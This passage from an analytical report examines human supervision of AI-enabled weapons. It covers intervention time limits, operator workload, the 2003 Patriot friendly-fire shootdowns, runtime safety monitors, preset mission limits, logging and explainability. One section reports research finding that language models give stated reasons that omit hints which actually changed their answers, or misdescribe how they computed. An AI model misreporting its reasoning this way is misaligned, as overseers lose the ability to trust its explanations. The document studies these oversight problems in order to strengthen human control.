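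Asking people to commit to an answer first should make them look at the evidence before the machine can influence them. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs against automation bias make people verify outputs independently. There may be no time for this when a missile is approaching, and people who have committed to an answer may defend it even if it is wrong. First answers are still worth recording in tests, because they give testers the person's unaided score and show which answers the machine changed.

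Dividing the task in advance is the most promising remedy, though the evidence is thin. It avoids having a weaker judge check a stronger one's work. In ranking targets, for example, the software might search the imagery while the officer checks information the software lacks, such as a recent report that civilians have moved into a building.

### A deployment threshold for teams

Officials who approve a team should therefore ask for the accuracy of the person alone, the machine alone and the two together, on comparable cases. Testers can assess the machine alone without letting it fire, by logging its recommendations before anyone acts on them and scoring them afterwards. The participants should come from the units that will use the system, and work at the speed and for the hours that operations demand. Developers should not change the software during scoring. Half of the participants should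 start with the machine and half without it, so that practice doesn't favour either arrangement.

The results should include *c* and *r* separately for each important kind of mistake, and the relative harm of each kind should be agreed before the test. A team that is less accurate overall than the machine may still deserve approval if it prevents enough wrongful strikes. If it doesn't prevent enough, officials should divide the work differently before they consider removing the person, who may be needed for legal judgments or for situations that never came up in testing. If the team makes more mistakes than the unaided person, its extra speed has to justify them.

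The test also has to be large enough to include many machine errors. In 1,000 independent cases with a machine that is right 90% of the time, the officer who catches 40% of errors and reverses 3% of correct answers would add about 13 correct answers on average. The margin of error would be about 14 either way, so even a test of that size could not establish that the officer's check helps. Testers can plant extra errors to learn faster, but operators who see frequent mistakes will watch more closely than they would in the field. At least some sessions should therefore keep errors as rare as they will be in use.

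The approval should also specify the machine accuracy at which the team passed. If an update raises that accuracy, the table of override conditions shows how much better the crews' judgment must become. Crews whose measured *c* and *r* don't meet the new condition should repeat the team test before they receive the update, even if the new software has passed all its own tests.

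## What a human supervisor can see and stop during a mission

During live supervision, the machine reports what it is doing, and a person has to notice the report, understand it and decide whether to intervene. If they intervene, a command has to travel back to the machine. The machine keeps working during all of these steps, so even an officer who is good at spotting its mistakes can't stop one that reaches the screen too late.

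### Whether there is time to intervene

Supervision works only if the chain takes less time than the machine needs to do something nobody can undo:

*report + understanding + decision + command < T*

*T* is the time from the start of the mistake to its irreversible effect. Understanding includes noticing that something needs attention.

Suppose the gun that defends a base mistakes a light aircraft for an attacking drone and will fire in 10 seconds. The gun's software takes 4 seconds to show the new target on the operator's console. The operator needs 6 seconds to notice it and work out what it is, and another 5 to decide. The stop command takes 1 second to reach the gun. The whole process takes 16 seconds, so the command arrives 6 seconds after the gun has fired. The operator therefore can't usefully supervise this engagement, even with a stop button.

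A faster data link would not be enough, because the operator alone takes 11 seconds. The gun could wait longer before firing if its sensors found targets farther away. Gaining the missing 6 seconds would require 300 metres of extra detection range against a drone flying at 50 metres a second, and 1.8 kilometres against a missile flying at 300 metres a second. If the base can't get that range, officers have to set the gun's limits before an attack, for instance by blocking fire towards flight paths or allowing automatic fire only when no friendly aircraft are nearby.

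An operator who is fast enough on average can still often be too late. Suppose better displays and training bring the whole chain down to an average of 9 seconds, with a standard deviation of 2 seconds. If the times follow a bell curve, the operator will still be too late in about 31% of engagements. To be late no more than 5% of the time, the operator would need a window of about 12.3 seconds. Testers should therefore measure how long the slower responses take, using crews who don't know when a mistake is coming. They also need a separate *T* for each weapon, because an operator can abort some missiles in flight, which adds time after launch, but can't stop a shell once it has been fired.

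Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes that Congress require at least 5 seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not cover time-critical defensive systems. The advocacy group worries that an operator with less time will approve the machine's decisions without scrutiny. But the rule's effect depends on when the clock starts. In the gun example, 5 seconds is just enough for an operator who already understands the situation. If the clock starts when the target appears on the console, the time runs out before the operator knows what the target is. The exclusion for defensive systems would also exempt the weapons with the shortest windows, including the gun. Requiring each programme to show that its own chain fits its own *T* would be harder to write into law but would address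 the problem more directly.

Staff officers who work from a ranked target list rarely face a 10-second deadline, but the software can recommend targets faster than they can check them. If it recommends 50 targets an hour, one officer has 72 seconds for each. An officer who needs 5 minutes to check the evidence properly can check only 12 of them, and the other 38 either wait or go through unchecked. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that critics raised this danger at a hearing in Washington in September.

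### How many machines one person can watch

When one operator looks after several vehicles, an alarm from one may have to wait while the operator deals with another. Researchers estimate how many vehicles a person can run from two times. *Neglect time* is how long a vehicle can work acceptably without attention, and *interaction time* is how long the operator needs to check it and give it new instructions. The number of vehicles is

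*N = neglect time / interaction time + 1*

If each drone can work alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention, one operator can handle 60 / 15 + 1 = 5 drones. After dealing with one drone, the operator has 60 seconds before it needs attention again, which is enough time for four others.

The formula assumes that the drones need help one at a time, at regular intervals. With five drones, the operator is busy for the whole 75-second cycle and cannot answer the radio or look at the wider situation. Real drones need help at irregular times. If each of the five needs attention at random for a fifth of the time, two or more will need it at once about 26% of the time, even before a backlog builds up. One correction adds the average wait to the interaction time. With a 10-second wait, the formula gives 60 / (15 + 10) + 1 = 3.4, so the operator can run three drones.

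*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) found in a simulation that the predicted number of drones an operator could control fell by up to 67% when the time drones spent waiting for the operator was included. The main cause of delay was operators losing track of the situation and not realising that drones needed attention. The prediction fell by 36% even for highly automated drones, which needed the operator only for exceptions.

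An enemy can set off several alarms at once. Suppose jamming affects all five drones and the operator spends 15 seconds on each. The operator starts on the last drone after a minute. If each drone will do something irreversible after 30 seconds, the operator can deal with only two in time. The formula doesn't include *T*, so it estimates how many drones a person can keep working. That may be many more than the person can stop, which is the number an official needs when approving a ratio of operators to armed drones.

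Fatigue lowers both numbers. If a tired operator needs 20 seconds for each drone instead of 15, the formula gives four drones instead of five. The operator may also miss the alarm. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators missed signals on long watches. He had people watch a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps, and they missed noticeably more of them after the first half hour. Psychologists call this decline the *vigilance decrement*. It is a particular problem for people supervising reliable machines, because they may watch for days without seeing anything worth stopping. Commanders can shorten shifts or insert practice alarms, though handling a practice alarm may delay the response to a real one.

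### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

A supervisor may have enough time and still be unable to make a good decision. Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, treat time as one of six dimensions of human control. The supervisor also needs to have a real choice of actions, be able to change what the system does, understand both the situation and the system, and predict the system's behaviour to some extent. Without enough of these, the supervisor has control in name only. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the American Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. The better-documented case shows how a crew can have time to decide but too little information to decide well.

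On 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, the Patriot display showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming directly at the Patriot crew. The system sent the aircraft an electronic "friend or foe" query and got no reply. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the airmen did not know about. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

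The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education, reports that three minutes passed between the system's classification of the Tornado and the jet's destruction, which may be longer than the crew had to decide. On either figure, the crew had much longer than the 16 seconds in the gun example, but what they could see supported the wrong answer. MIT Technology Review explains that a Patriot control station displays the computers' conclusions as icons. An icon for a missile gives the operator little reason to suspect that the object is a jet.

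The British inquiry identified several reasons for the wrong conclusion. The system's criteria were broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado's descent matched them. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted friend-or-foe signal that all coalition aircraft used. The Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

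The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew could not have known that, and if the icon had been right, waiting might have killed them. US Central Command, which ran the war, found that they had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed their procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), an article from DVIDS, the US military's media service. That finding clears the crew, but also means another crew could have followed the same rules and fired again.

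Eleven days later, two Patriot batteries mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for an incoming Iraqi missile, and the shootdown killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time, soldiers had violated launch procedures. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that the published summary of the investigation did not describe the violations in detail or explain the misidentification. The summary is therefore a weaker guide to what the crews could have stopped.

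The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, reviewed Patriot's performance in the whole campaign. In 30 days, Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The board judged eight engagements successful and the ninth probably so. In that time, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. With about 60 Patriot units deployed, the board estimated that possible observations of friendly aircraft numbered in the millions. If there were two million, even a system that made only one dangerous error per million observations would be expected to make two.

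The board found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more oversight and control, with new software, displays and training to support them. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths, which supporters of automation can cite, but they came over a month, and the crews might have handled such a slow attack with closer human control. In a larger raid, the automatic mode would be more valuable and operators would have less time to check it.

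Supervisors who are given more control also need practice, because a stop button does not give them the skills to use it. The Army acknowledged in a briefing, quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and that some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied".

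After the Tornado inquiry, the British ministry said it was carrying out recommendations for closer airspace planning and a cockpit warning whenever the transponder failed. Another recommendation was for an air-traffic authority to check each aircraft's transponder after take-off. By the end of 2004, the US Army said it had improved Patriot by changing its hardware, software and tactics. The British measures would mostly have given the people and the machine better information. The Tornado case suggests this was more urgent than giving the crew another minute.

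### Limits that a machine can enforce

A second piece of software can sometimes react in time when a person cannot. This approach, called *runtime assurance*, adds a separate, simpler check to a complex system. A monitor repeatedly measures something, such as a drone's height, and compares it with a limit that engineers set beforehand. If the drone is about to cross the limit, a switch transfers control from the complex software to a simple, thoroughly tested fallback, such as a climb. Once the drone is safe, the complex software can take over again.

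The switch has to act before the drone reaches the limit. Suppose a drone is descending at 20 metres a second and must not go below 100 metres. During the half-second that the monitor needs to respond, the drone falls 10 metres. If the fallback can slow its descent by 10 metres a second every second, stopping takes another

*20² / (2 × 10) = 20 metres*

The switch must therefore act at 130 metres or higher. If the drone descends twice as fast, it falls 20 metres before the monitor responds and 80 metres while it slows down, so the switch must act at 200 metres. Engineers can calculate this limit without knowing why the complex software made the drone dive. The limit will hold if they have the speeds and delays right and the fallback works.

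The US Air Force has used this approach on its F-16 fighters since 2014. Their automatic ground-collision avoidance system repeatedly uses the aircraft's position and speed to calculate the path it would follow if it pulled up now, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. When the path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the aircraft level, pulls up at about 5 g and returns control to the pilot.

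By the early 2020s, the Air Force and Lockheed Martin, the aircraft's manufacturer, credited the system with saving more than ten pilots. During training over Arizona in 2016, a student passed out in a hard turn and his F-16 dived towards the ground. His instructor, flying another aircraft, saw the danger and shouted over the radio for him to recover, and then the system pulled the aircraft out of the dive. The instructor knew what needed to be done but had no way to send a command to the student's controls.

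The number of saves is strong evidence that the system works when it is needed. An overall assessment would also have to count unnecessary interventions and crashes that the system failed to prevent. The designers ranked avoiding a collision third, after doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way. They made the system wait until the last moment because pilots would switch off one that kept interrupting deliberate low flying. The system cannot save an aircraft that no longer responds to its controls.

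Altitude suits this sort of check because instruments can measure it, the limit has a clear value, and climbing is usually safe. Whether a person is a civilian is much harder to check. A camera can record someone's size and movements, and perhaps that they are carrying something long. But under the laws of war, civilian status depends on whether they belong to an armed force or are taking a direct part in the fighting. A farmer who carries a rifle to guard his animals may be a civilian, while an unarmed soldier driving a lorry is not. A monitor would have to infer this from much the same pictures as the software it was checking, so it could make the same mistakes. The obvious fallback, holding fire, may leave friendly soldiers exposed to attack.

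ABC 17 News reports that designers can build weapons to try to avoid civilians, but that the technology is not ready to weigh how much civilian harm an attack can justify. Experts told the station that people should never hand over that judgment. Engineers can still enforce some related limits, such as a minimum distance from every hospital on a list. Targeting experts quoted by Bloomberg suggested automatically checking targets against public sources such as Google Maps and sending anomalies to a person. Such a check might catch a school that appears on the map, but it would miss a family sheltering in an abandoned barracks. The limits are worth having, provided nobody assumes that a weapon operating within these limits can recognise civilians.

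### Limits set before launch

Commanders can also restrict where a weapon searches, for how long, what types of target it attacks and how many times it may strike. CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), by the former deputy defense secretary Robert Work, describes a weapon for which such limits were not enough. After the 1991 Gulf War, American engineers developed LOCAAS, a small flying weapon that could search 62 square miles for mobile missile launchers. It did well in tests, but defense leaders never fielded it because they feared it would attack the wrong things, especially over larger areas and longer missions. A data link would have let a human supervise it, but would have made the weapon more expensive and given an enemy something else to attack.

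A weapon that searches a larger area has more chances to mistake a harmless object for a target. Suppose it mistakes one harmless truck in 100 for a launcher, and the area contains two harmless trucks per square kilometre. If the weapon searches 10 square kilometres, it will examine 20 trucks and make 0.2 mistakes on average. In an area the size of LOCAAS's, about 160 square kilometres, it will examine 320 trucks and make about three mistakes. If 100 more trucks drive through every hour, each extra hour of searching adds another mistake on average. Limiting the weapon to one engagement prevents it from attacking every truck it misidentifies, but the one truck it attacks may still be harmless.

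Jamming affects these controls differently.

| Control | What remains when the link is jammed | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Area | The weapon stays inside, if it can still navigate | Keep civilians from entering |
| Duration | The search ends on time | End the search early after a ceasefire or new report |
| Target type | The weapon ignores anything it does not match to the approved type | Correct a wrong match |
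| Number of engagements | The weapon cannot exceed the maximum | Ensure that each strike is on a valid target |
| Live approval of every strike | No new strikes, if the weapon requires approval | Let an urgent attack go ahead |
| Live power to stop | Nothing, unless the weapon is built to stop when it loses contact | Stop a mistake in progress |

Even a limit on the area where a weapon may operate needs protection against jamming, because an enemy that jams the data link may also jam satellite navigation. The weapon then needs another way to establish its position, or a rule that makes it stop when its position estimate becomes too uncertain.

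Engineers have to decide in advance what a weapon does when it loses contact. If it stops attacking, an enemy can defeat it with a jammer, but if it continues, the operator cannot intervene just when the enemy is trying to disrupt the mission. One compromise is to let it finish attacks on targets a person has already selected but not choose new ones. The 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons required this of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles. The compromise does little for a weapon meant to find its own targets, so whether that weapon may continue has to depend on the preset limits.

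Work opposes requiring live supervision of every autonomous weapon. His example is an American bomb that releases 40 small munitions over a group of armoured vehicles. Each munition picks a vehicle and attacks it within seconds, so supervising them individually would take 40 operators. He warns that such a requirement could push commanders towards less precise weapons, which might harm more bystanders.

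Work is right that nobody could usefully supervise each munition. But a person could still check the whole group of vehicles shortly before the bomb releases its munitions, and Work accepts intermediate checks where they are feasible and valuable. His example therefore supports putting the last human check earlier. His broader claim that weapons with autonomous functions have been safe and reliable in combat for eight decades is less convincing, because he includes Patriot among them.

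Preset limits also become less reliable as the situation changes. A road that is empty at launch may be full of refugees an hour later. Boardman and McNeish note that forces that rely on control set in advance have to allow for legal and moral contingencies before the mission begins. Live control can help with the contingencies they miss, for as long as the link works. A sensible arrangement would let an operator shrink the search area or end the mission at any time, but require a commander's approval to enlarge the area or add a type of target. If the link failed, the weapon would then still be within limits that a commander had approved.

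### AI that starts actions under human monitoring

The joint targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 makes it more urgent to settle what supervision means. According to the Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the doctrine describes current systems as keeping a person in the loop to start actions. It also describes a future move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and suggests that the speed of future war may require fully autonomous systems. But a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions."

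The doctrine is unclassified but not public. A Joint Staff spokesperson confirmed that it has a new chapter covering AI. The U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026) reports that the service has updated its own targeting doctrine to match the joint one. The Air Force summary mentions 50 revised definitions and new requirements on civilian harm, but not AI, so Bloomberg is the only source for the wording about AI starting actions. Bloomberg also reports that the doctrine warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight, and that it says commanders remain responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of operations in their area.

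The doctrine and the official's statement are easiest to reconcile if one describes the future and the other the present. Both could also hold in the future if AI started some actions and people started others. Suppose software detects a possible missile launcher, sends a surveillance drone to look at it and reserves a missile for an attack. An officer, who is on the loop at this stage, watches these steps and can cancel them. The software then stops, and the missile is launched only if the officer, now in the loop, orders it.

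If the software launches the missile unless someone objects within 10 seconds, the officer is on the loop for the strike too, and the Pentagon's statement is no longer true in its ordinary sense. An officer who takes 16 seconds to respond would not have useful control even on the loop. Approving the general plan that morning would not put the officer back in the loop for this launch, although it might satisfy the directive's looser standard of appropriate human judgment.

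The official did not define "critical operational decisions", and some preparations may themselves be critical. Sending the only available drone to one site leaves another unwatched, and the drone's arrival may warn the enemy. Preparations can also narrow the officer's choices. If the software has reserved the missile and the launcher is about to drive away, the officer may have 30 seconds to accept a plan, which is too little time to ask for an alternative. Although the missile cannot launch without the officer's approval, automation bias could then lead the officer to give it with almost no scrutiny.

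The White House memorandum's requirement that AI systems be controllable is too broad to settle what a supervisor must be able to see and stop. Software that mislabels photographs can meet it if someone corrects the errors the next day, but nobody can correct a strike that way. Monitoring AI that starts attacks would require that a person can see what the system is about to do and why, and can stop it before the irreversible step. A unit could demonstrate this by timing its operators as they supervise the expected number of simultaneous actions, late in a shift and with the link jammed.

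The doctrine and the Pentagon's statement can both hold only if the software also stops before every strike and waits for an order, however long the officer takes. If the department removes that pause to gain speed, it should stop describing the officer as in the loop. If operators cannot intervene in time, commanders are relying on limits set in advance, so officials should judge the weapon as one that nobody can stop after launch.

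## Records, explanations and incident reports after use

If a weapon acts too fast for anyone to stop it, people can still find out afterwards what went wrong and try to prevent a repeat, but only if someone suspects a mistake. Motley's Brookings commentary describes a case in which a mistake could go unnoticed. Image-recognition software that picks targets for air strikes confuses two buildings and designates the wrong one, which happens to have enemy fighters in it too. The strike kills them, the unit reports a success, and the operators may never learn that the software failed.

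### From log to correction

Suppose a commander orders a strike on building A, the software marks building B, 60 metres away, and an operator approves the mark. A week later, an analyst updating a map notices that A is still standing. The software may have matched the wrong building to the reference picture in the order, or someone may have typed B's coordinates into the order. The operator may have chosen B deliberately after seeing fighters there, or the weapon may have missed. Each explanation calls for a different correction, and investigators need several records to tell them apart.

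| Record | What it should contain | What it helps to settle here |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor input | The original images, with times, camera positions and any gaps | Whether anyone could have told A from B |
| Software version | The model, its settings, and the maps and target data loaded that day | Whether engineers can rerun the same system |
| Output | The building marked, the stated confidence and the alternatives ranked below it | Whether the software considered A |
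| What the operator saw | The screen as it appeared, including warnings and delays | Whether the operator had any reason for doubt |
| What the operator did | Every selection, override and approval, with its time | Whether the operator chose B or only accepted it |
| Result | The point of impact, the damage, who was there and how anyone knows | Whether the weapon hit the building it was aimed at |

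Investigators also need the original order to compare what happened with what the commander intended. All the clocks have to agree too. If the console's clock runs three seconds ahead of the aircraft's, a proper approval can appear to come after the weapon's release, and if it runs behind, a late approval can look proper.

In this example, the weapon did not miss, because it hit the point the software marked. The order contains A's coordinates, which rules out a typing error. The operator approved B after four seconds, on a screen that showed only B, enlarged, with a 94% match. That leaves the software, so engineers run the original images through the version used that day, and it marks B again. Now that they can reproduce the failure, they can change one thing at a time. When they replace the reference picture of A, which predates the building's new roof, the software marks A.

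The immediate cause is therefore an outdated picture, and retraining the software would have been the wrong fix. If the rerun had marked A at the first attempt, the engineers would have had to check whether the log was missing an input or the software behaved differently from one run to the next.

Replacing the outdated picture corrects only that target. A fuller correction would also find every other target whose picture predates building work and search past missions for the same mistake. The screen could also show the picture's date and the second-best match, which would have given the operator a reason to question the match. If the software has to change, testers repeat the affected tests, and the supplier needs the government's approval for any material change. Someone then has to tell the other units that use the same software and check later that the fault has not returned.

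Records on this scale need a lot of storage and bandwidth. Video at 10 megabits a second takes up 4.5 gigabytes an hour, so 100 drones that each fly five hours a day would produce about 2.25 terabytes daily. Storage on the ground can hold that much, but a jammed data link cannot transmit it, and an attack drone destroys its own recorder when it strikes. The drone could send a last image, its software version and its chosen target before impact. But a 200-kilobyte image takes 16 seconds to send at 100 kilobits a second, so the record may still lack the final seconds before impact, which matter most. A second drone that films the strike can supply some of the missing footage.

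### Reviewing successes

Investigating only failed missions would miss Motley's case. It would also make the software's reliability seem to depend on the neighbourhood. Suppose the software picks the wrong building in 10 of every 100 strikes, and every correctly chosen building has fighters in it. In an enemy compound where 80% of the neighbouring buildings also hold fighters, eight of the ten mistakes look like successes, so the unit records a success rate of 98%. If the unit moves to a town where only 5% of the neighbouring buildings hold fighters, the recorded rate falls to 90.5%. Commanders might think the software had got worse, even though its error rate had not changed.

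The remedy is to record both whether each strike achieved its purpose and whether it hit the intended target. Someone also has to check the target in a random sample of apparent successes. If eight of 98 apparent successes hit the wrong target, checking 10 strikes gives a 59% chance of finding at least one of the eight, and checking 20 gives an 85% chance.

Motley worries more about later versions of the software. If developers treat the lucky strike as a correct example and train on it, they teach the next version to confuse the two buildings. A hidden mistake can therefore spread from one mission to every unit that receives the update.

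### What explanations can add

A log records a program's inputs and outputs, but not how it got from one to the other. *Explainability* is the degree to which a person can learn why a system produced a given output. Motley wants explanations of successes as well as failures, since people who do not know why a mission worked may be unable to repeat it. Reviewers also cannot identify errors just by looking for strange decisions. In its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played a move that onlookers took for a mistake but that turned the game in the program's favour. An odd target recommendation might likewise be an error, or it might reflect something the staff overlooked.

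DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran an explainable AI programme from 2017 to 2021 that paid about a dozen teams to build systems that could explain their outputs and to test the explanations on users. In a 2021 retrospective, Gunning and colleagues reported that users preferred systems with explanations, but performed better with them only when the task was hard enough. Explanations could also take so much effort to work through that performance suffered. They helped more when the AI was wrong. The programme ended before language models became common, but its results suggest that explanations may be more useful to an investigator with a week to study one error than to an operator with 10 seconds.

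The most direct approach is to build a model simple enough to read. A program for ranking possible missile launchers might add two points for a long tube, add one for an escort vehicle and subtract five for a school within 200 metres. A reviewer can see how the program reached a score and dispute any of the numbers. Motley warns that more complex algorithms tend to be more accurate but harder to explain, and she argues that developers and policymakers have to decide whether they value accuracy or ease of explanation more.

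Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, disputes that there is a general trade-off between accuracy and explainability. In a 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, she argued that when data comes in meaningful categories, simple models often do about as well as complex ones. Her best-known example is a rule of a few lines that uses age, sex and previous offences to predict whether a person will be arrested again within two years. It was about as accurate as a commercial program that may use more than 130 pieces of information. She also criticised a chart in DARPA's material that showed accuracy falling as explainability rose, because the chart was not based on real data.

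Rudin's evidence is strongest for data that fits in a table. A program that ranks targets by vehicle counts, past sightings and distances may well have an equally accurate readable version. Raw images are harder because no single pixel means anything. Rudin and her colleagues have built image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with stored examples, but a reviewer still has to trust the software's measure of similarity. For each program, officials can require the supplier to build a readable version and test it against the complex one. If the complex model is right 92% of the time and the readable one 91%, the complex model avoids one more error in 100 cases, and officials can decide whether that justifies giving up a model they can inspect.

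Other methods try to explain the complex model without changing it. Some highlight the parts of an image that most affected the output. In a 2016 demonstration, researchers deliberately trained a classifier on photographs in which the wolves stood in snow and the huskies did not, and the highlights showed that it was detecting snow. In the wrong-building case, highlights on a roof would direct engineers to the roof but would not show whether the software had reacted to its shape, colour or shadow. Some highlighting methods are also unreliable. Adebayo and colleagues showed in 2018 that certain methods produced much the same highlights after they replaced the model's learned settings with random ones, so those highlights could not have explained what the model had learned.

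Rudin has a more basic objection to explaining a complex model from outside with a simplified account. If the account matches the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong about the other 10%, and investigators cannot easily tell which kind they are looking at. They also tend to study unusual cases, where the account may be least reliable.

Language models can give reasons in ordinary sentences. These explanations are the easiest to read and among the easiest to over-trust. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced how one of its models added 36 and 59. One internal pathway estimated the size of the answer while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it instead described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

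Other Anthropic researchers measured the problem in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with added hints, such as a note that a professor favoured one of the answers. When a hint changed a model's answer, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are old, so the percentages may not fit current ones. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) compared two models' written reasoning with measurements of their internal activity. On easy questions, the researchers could often read the final answer from that activity long before it appeared in the written reasoning. On harder questions, the written steps followed the internal changes more closely.

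Stated reasons are therefore weak evidence. For example, a language model might draft a strike option and justify it by the target's distance from a road, when a commander's earlier remark in the same conversation decided the choice. Investigators could remove the remark and run the request again several times. If the recommendation usually changes, the remark influenced it, whatever reason the model gave. Explanations from the other methods need testing too. Highlights on the roof can suggest a cause, but investigators would have to replace the reference picture and rerun the software to test it. An earlier count of published papers found that few researchers test explanations on people, so officials should not assume that a supplier's explanation screen helps anyone.

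### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of American and Israeli strikes on Iran, a missile hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian officials reported more than 100 deaths, most of them children. In March, The New York Times reported the preliminary findings of a US military investigation, as described by officials and others familiar with them. The investigation found that the United States was responsible and that officers had prepared the target's coordinates from outdated intelligence. The school stood next to an Iranian naval base, and its building had once been part of it. Reports that American forces were using AI in the campaign had raised the question of whether AI contributed to the mistake. Officials told the newspaper that new technology was unlikely to have caused it, and the March account did not show that AI played any role in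 choosing the school.

An investigator would have to find out who created the target's database entry, which images they used, when anyone last checked it, and whether anyone had noticed that the building was now a school. If an analyst reported the change but the report never reached the targeting staff, the organisation needs to change how it shares intelligence. If nobody had looked at the site for years, commanders need a rule about how old the evidence for a target may be.

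Investigators need separate records to establish what role AI played, and they need evidence even to conclude that it played none. Software could have proposed the target, ranked it, prepared its file or done nothing. Suppose, hypothetically, that a program ranked a list containing an outdated entry for a naval building that had become a school. The program could work as designed and still put the school near the top. It would not have created the error, but it might have made the entry look recently checked, or moved it forward too quickly for a person to examine it. Investigators can distinguish these cases only if staff kept the list and recorded the software version and when people opened the file.

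Investigators also need to know what the people who approved the target saw. A reviewer would have little reason to doubt an undated label that reads "naval building", but strong reason to doubt one with an old date beside a recent photograph of a playground, given more than a few seconds to look. Evidence from the site also matters, including weapon fragments, video, and the accounts of parents and teachers who know when the school opened. American investigators may be unable to visit a site in enemy territory, so some of the best evidence may come from people outside the military.

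### Counting faults after fielding

One investigation can explain one error. To find out whether a system is getting worse, a unit has to count its errors and compare the count with what testing predicted. Suppose tests predict an average of two faults in 1,000 hours of use, and a unit records six. If faults occur independently at a steady rate, the chance of exactly *k* faults when the average is *m* is

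*P(k) = e⁻ᵐ × mᵏ / k!*

With *m* = 2, the chances of zero to five faults add up to about 98.3%, so six or more would occur by chance alone about 1.7% of the time. Seeing six or more is a good reason to investigate drift, but it does not mean there is a 98.3% chance that the system has changed. The probability of drift also depends on what else the unit knows, such as whether it has just moved to a new theatre or installed an update.

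The 1.7% figure needs several other checks. If an army monitors 50 identical systems for 1,000 hours each, there is about a 57% chance that at least one will have six or more faults even if none has changed. If a single sandstorm caused five of the six faults, the faults were not independent, and the storm needs investigating. The prediction may also be uncertain. If it came from four faults in 2,000 hours of testing, a comparison that allows for the uncertainty in both counts raises the figure from 1.7% to about 7.7%.

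A unit that waits for six faults will also often miss a real rise in the fault rate. If the true rate doubles to four per 1,000 hours, the unit has only about a 21% chance of seeing six or more in the next 1,000. Pooling the records of several units makes such a rise easier to detect. Over 5,000 hours, the rate found in testing would produce an average of 10 faults, and if that rate hasn't changed, the chance of 18 or more is about 1.4%. If the rate has doubled, the chance is 70%. Units that use the same version in similar conditions therefore have a practical reason to share their logs.

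Staff may not be able to count ranking software's faults until very late, because nobody learns what was at most of the places it listed. In the meantime, they can track how much the software flags. If surveillance software flagged 1.1% of vehicles as launchers in May and 3% in June, more of the vehicles may have been launchers, or the software's behaviour may have changed. Staff can also track how often officers reject the software's results, though a fall in rejections could mean either that the software has improved or that the officers have stopped checking. Only a sample with independently confirmed answers can show which.

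All of these counts depend on people reporting what they see. If crews report only a third of faults, six real faults become two reports, and the system appears to perform as predicted. Crews may not recognise a fault, may have no time to fill in a form, or may fear blame for approving a bad recommendation. They may also worry that commanders will take away a system they like. Inspectors can measure some of this under-reporting by checking the logs. Suppose they find 25 faults in 5,000 hours of logs, and crews reported 10 of them. The crews reported 40%, so a reported rate of two per 1,000 hours corresponds to a real rate of about five. A sudden rise in reports can be a good sign if the unit has just made reporting easier, which is another reason to audit the logs as well as count the forms.

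Because units come to rely on a system, officials should decide before they field it what will follow from these counts. A workable plan might look like this:

| Trigger | First response | What would allow normal use again |
|---|---|---|
| A strike on friendly forces or civilians that the machine may have caused | Suspend that function wherever the same version is in use | A tested correction, or evidence that the machine was not the cause |
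| More faults than the agreed limit | Examine the logs and restrict use to conditions without the faults | A known cause, and an acceptable rate over enough hours |
| A new sensor, theatre or enemy tactic | Keep to the approved conditions | Tests that cover the change |
| Missing logs, or reports that suddenly stop | Limit tasks whose approval depended on monitoring | Working records and an audited sample |
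| The same serious fault after a correction | Withdraw the function | A new approval |

The strictness of the fault limit should depend on how much the response disrupts operations. With a 1.7% chance of a false alarm in each 1,000-hour check, a system checked monthly has about an 18% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. That is tolerable if an engineer responds by reading the logs, but it would be wasteful if every alarm took a base's only defence against drones out of service. In that case, the commander needs a substitute ready or a narrower restriction that removes most of the danger, such as blocking fire in one direction.

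### The Pentagon's tenets and the GAO survey

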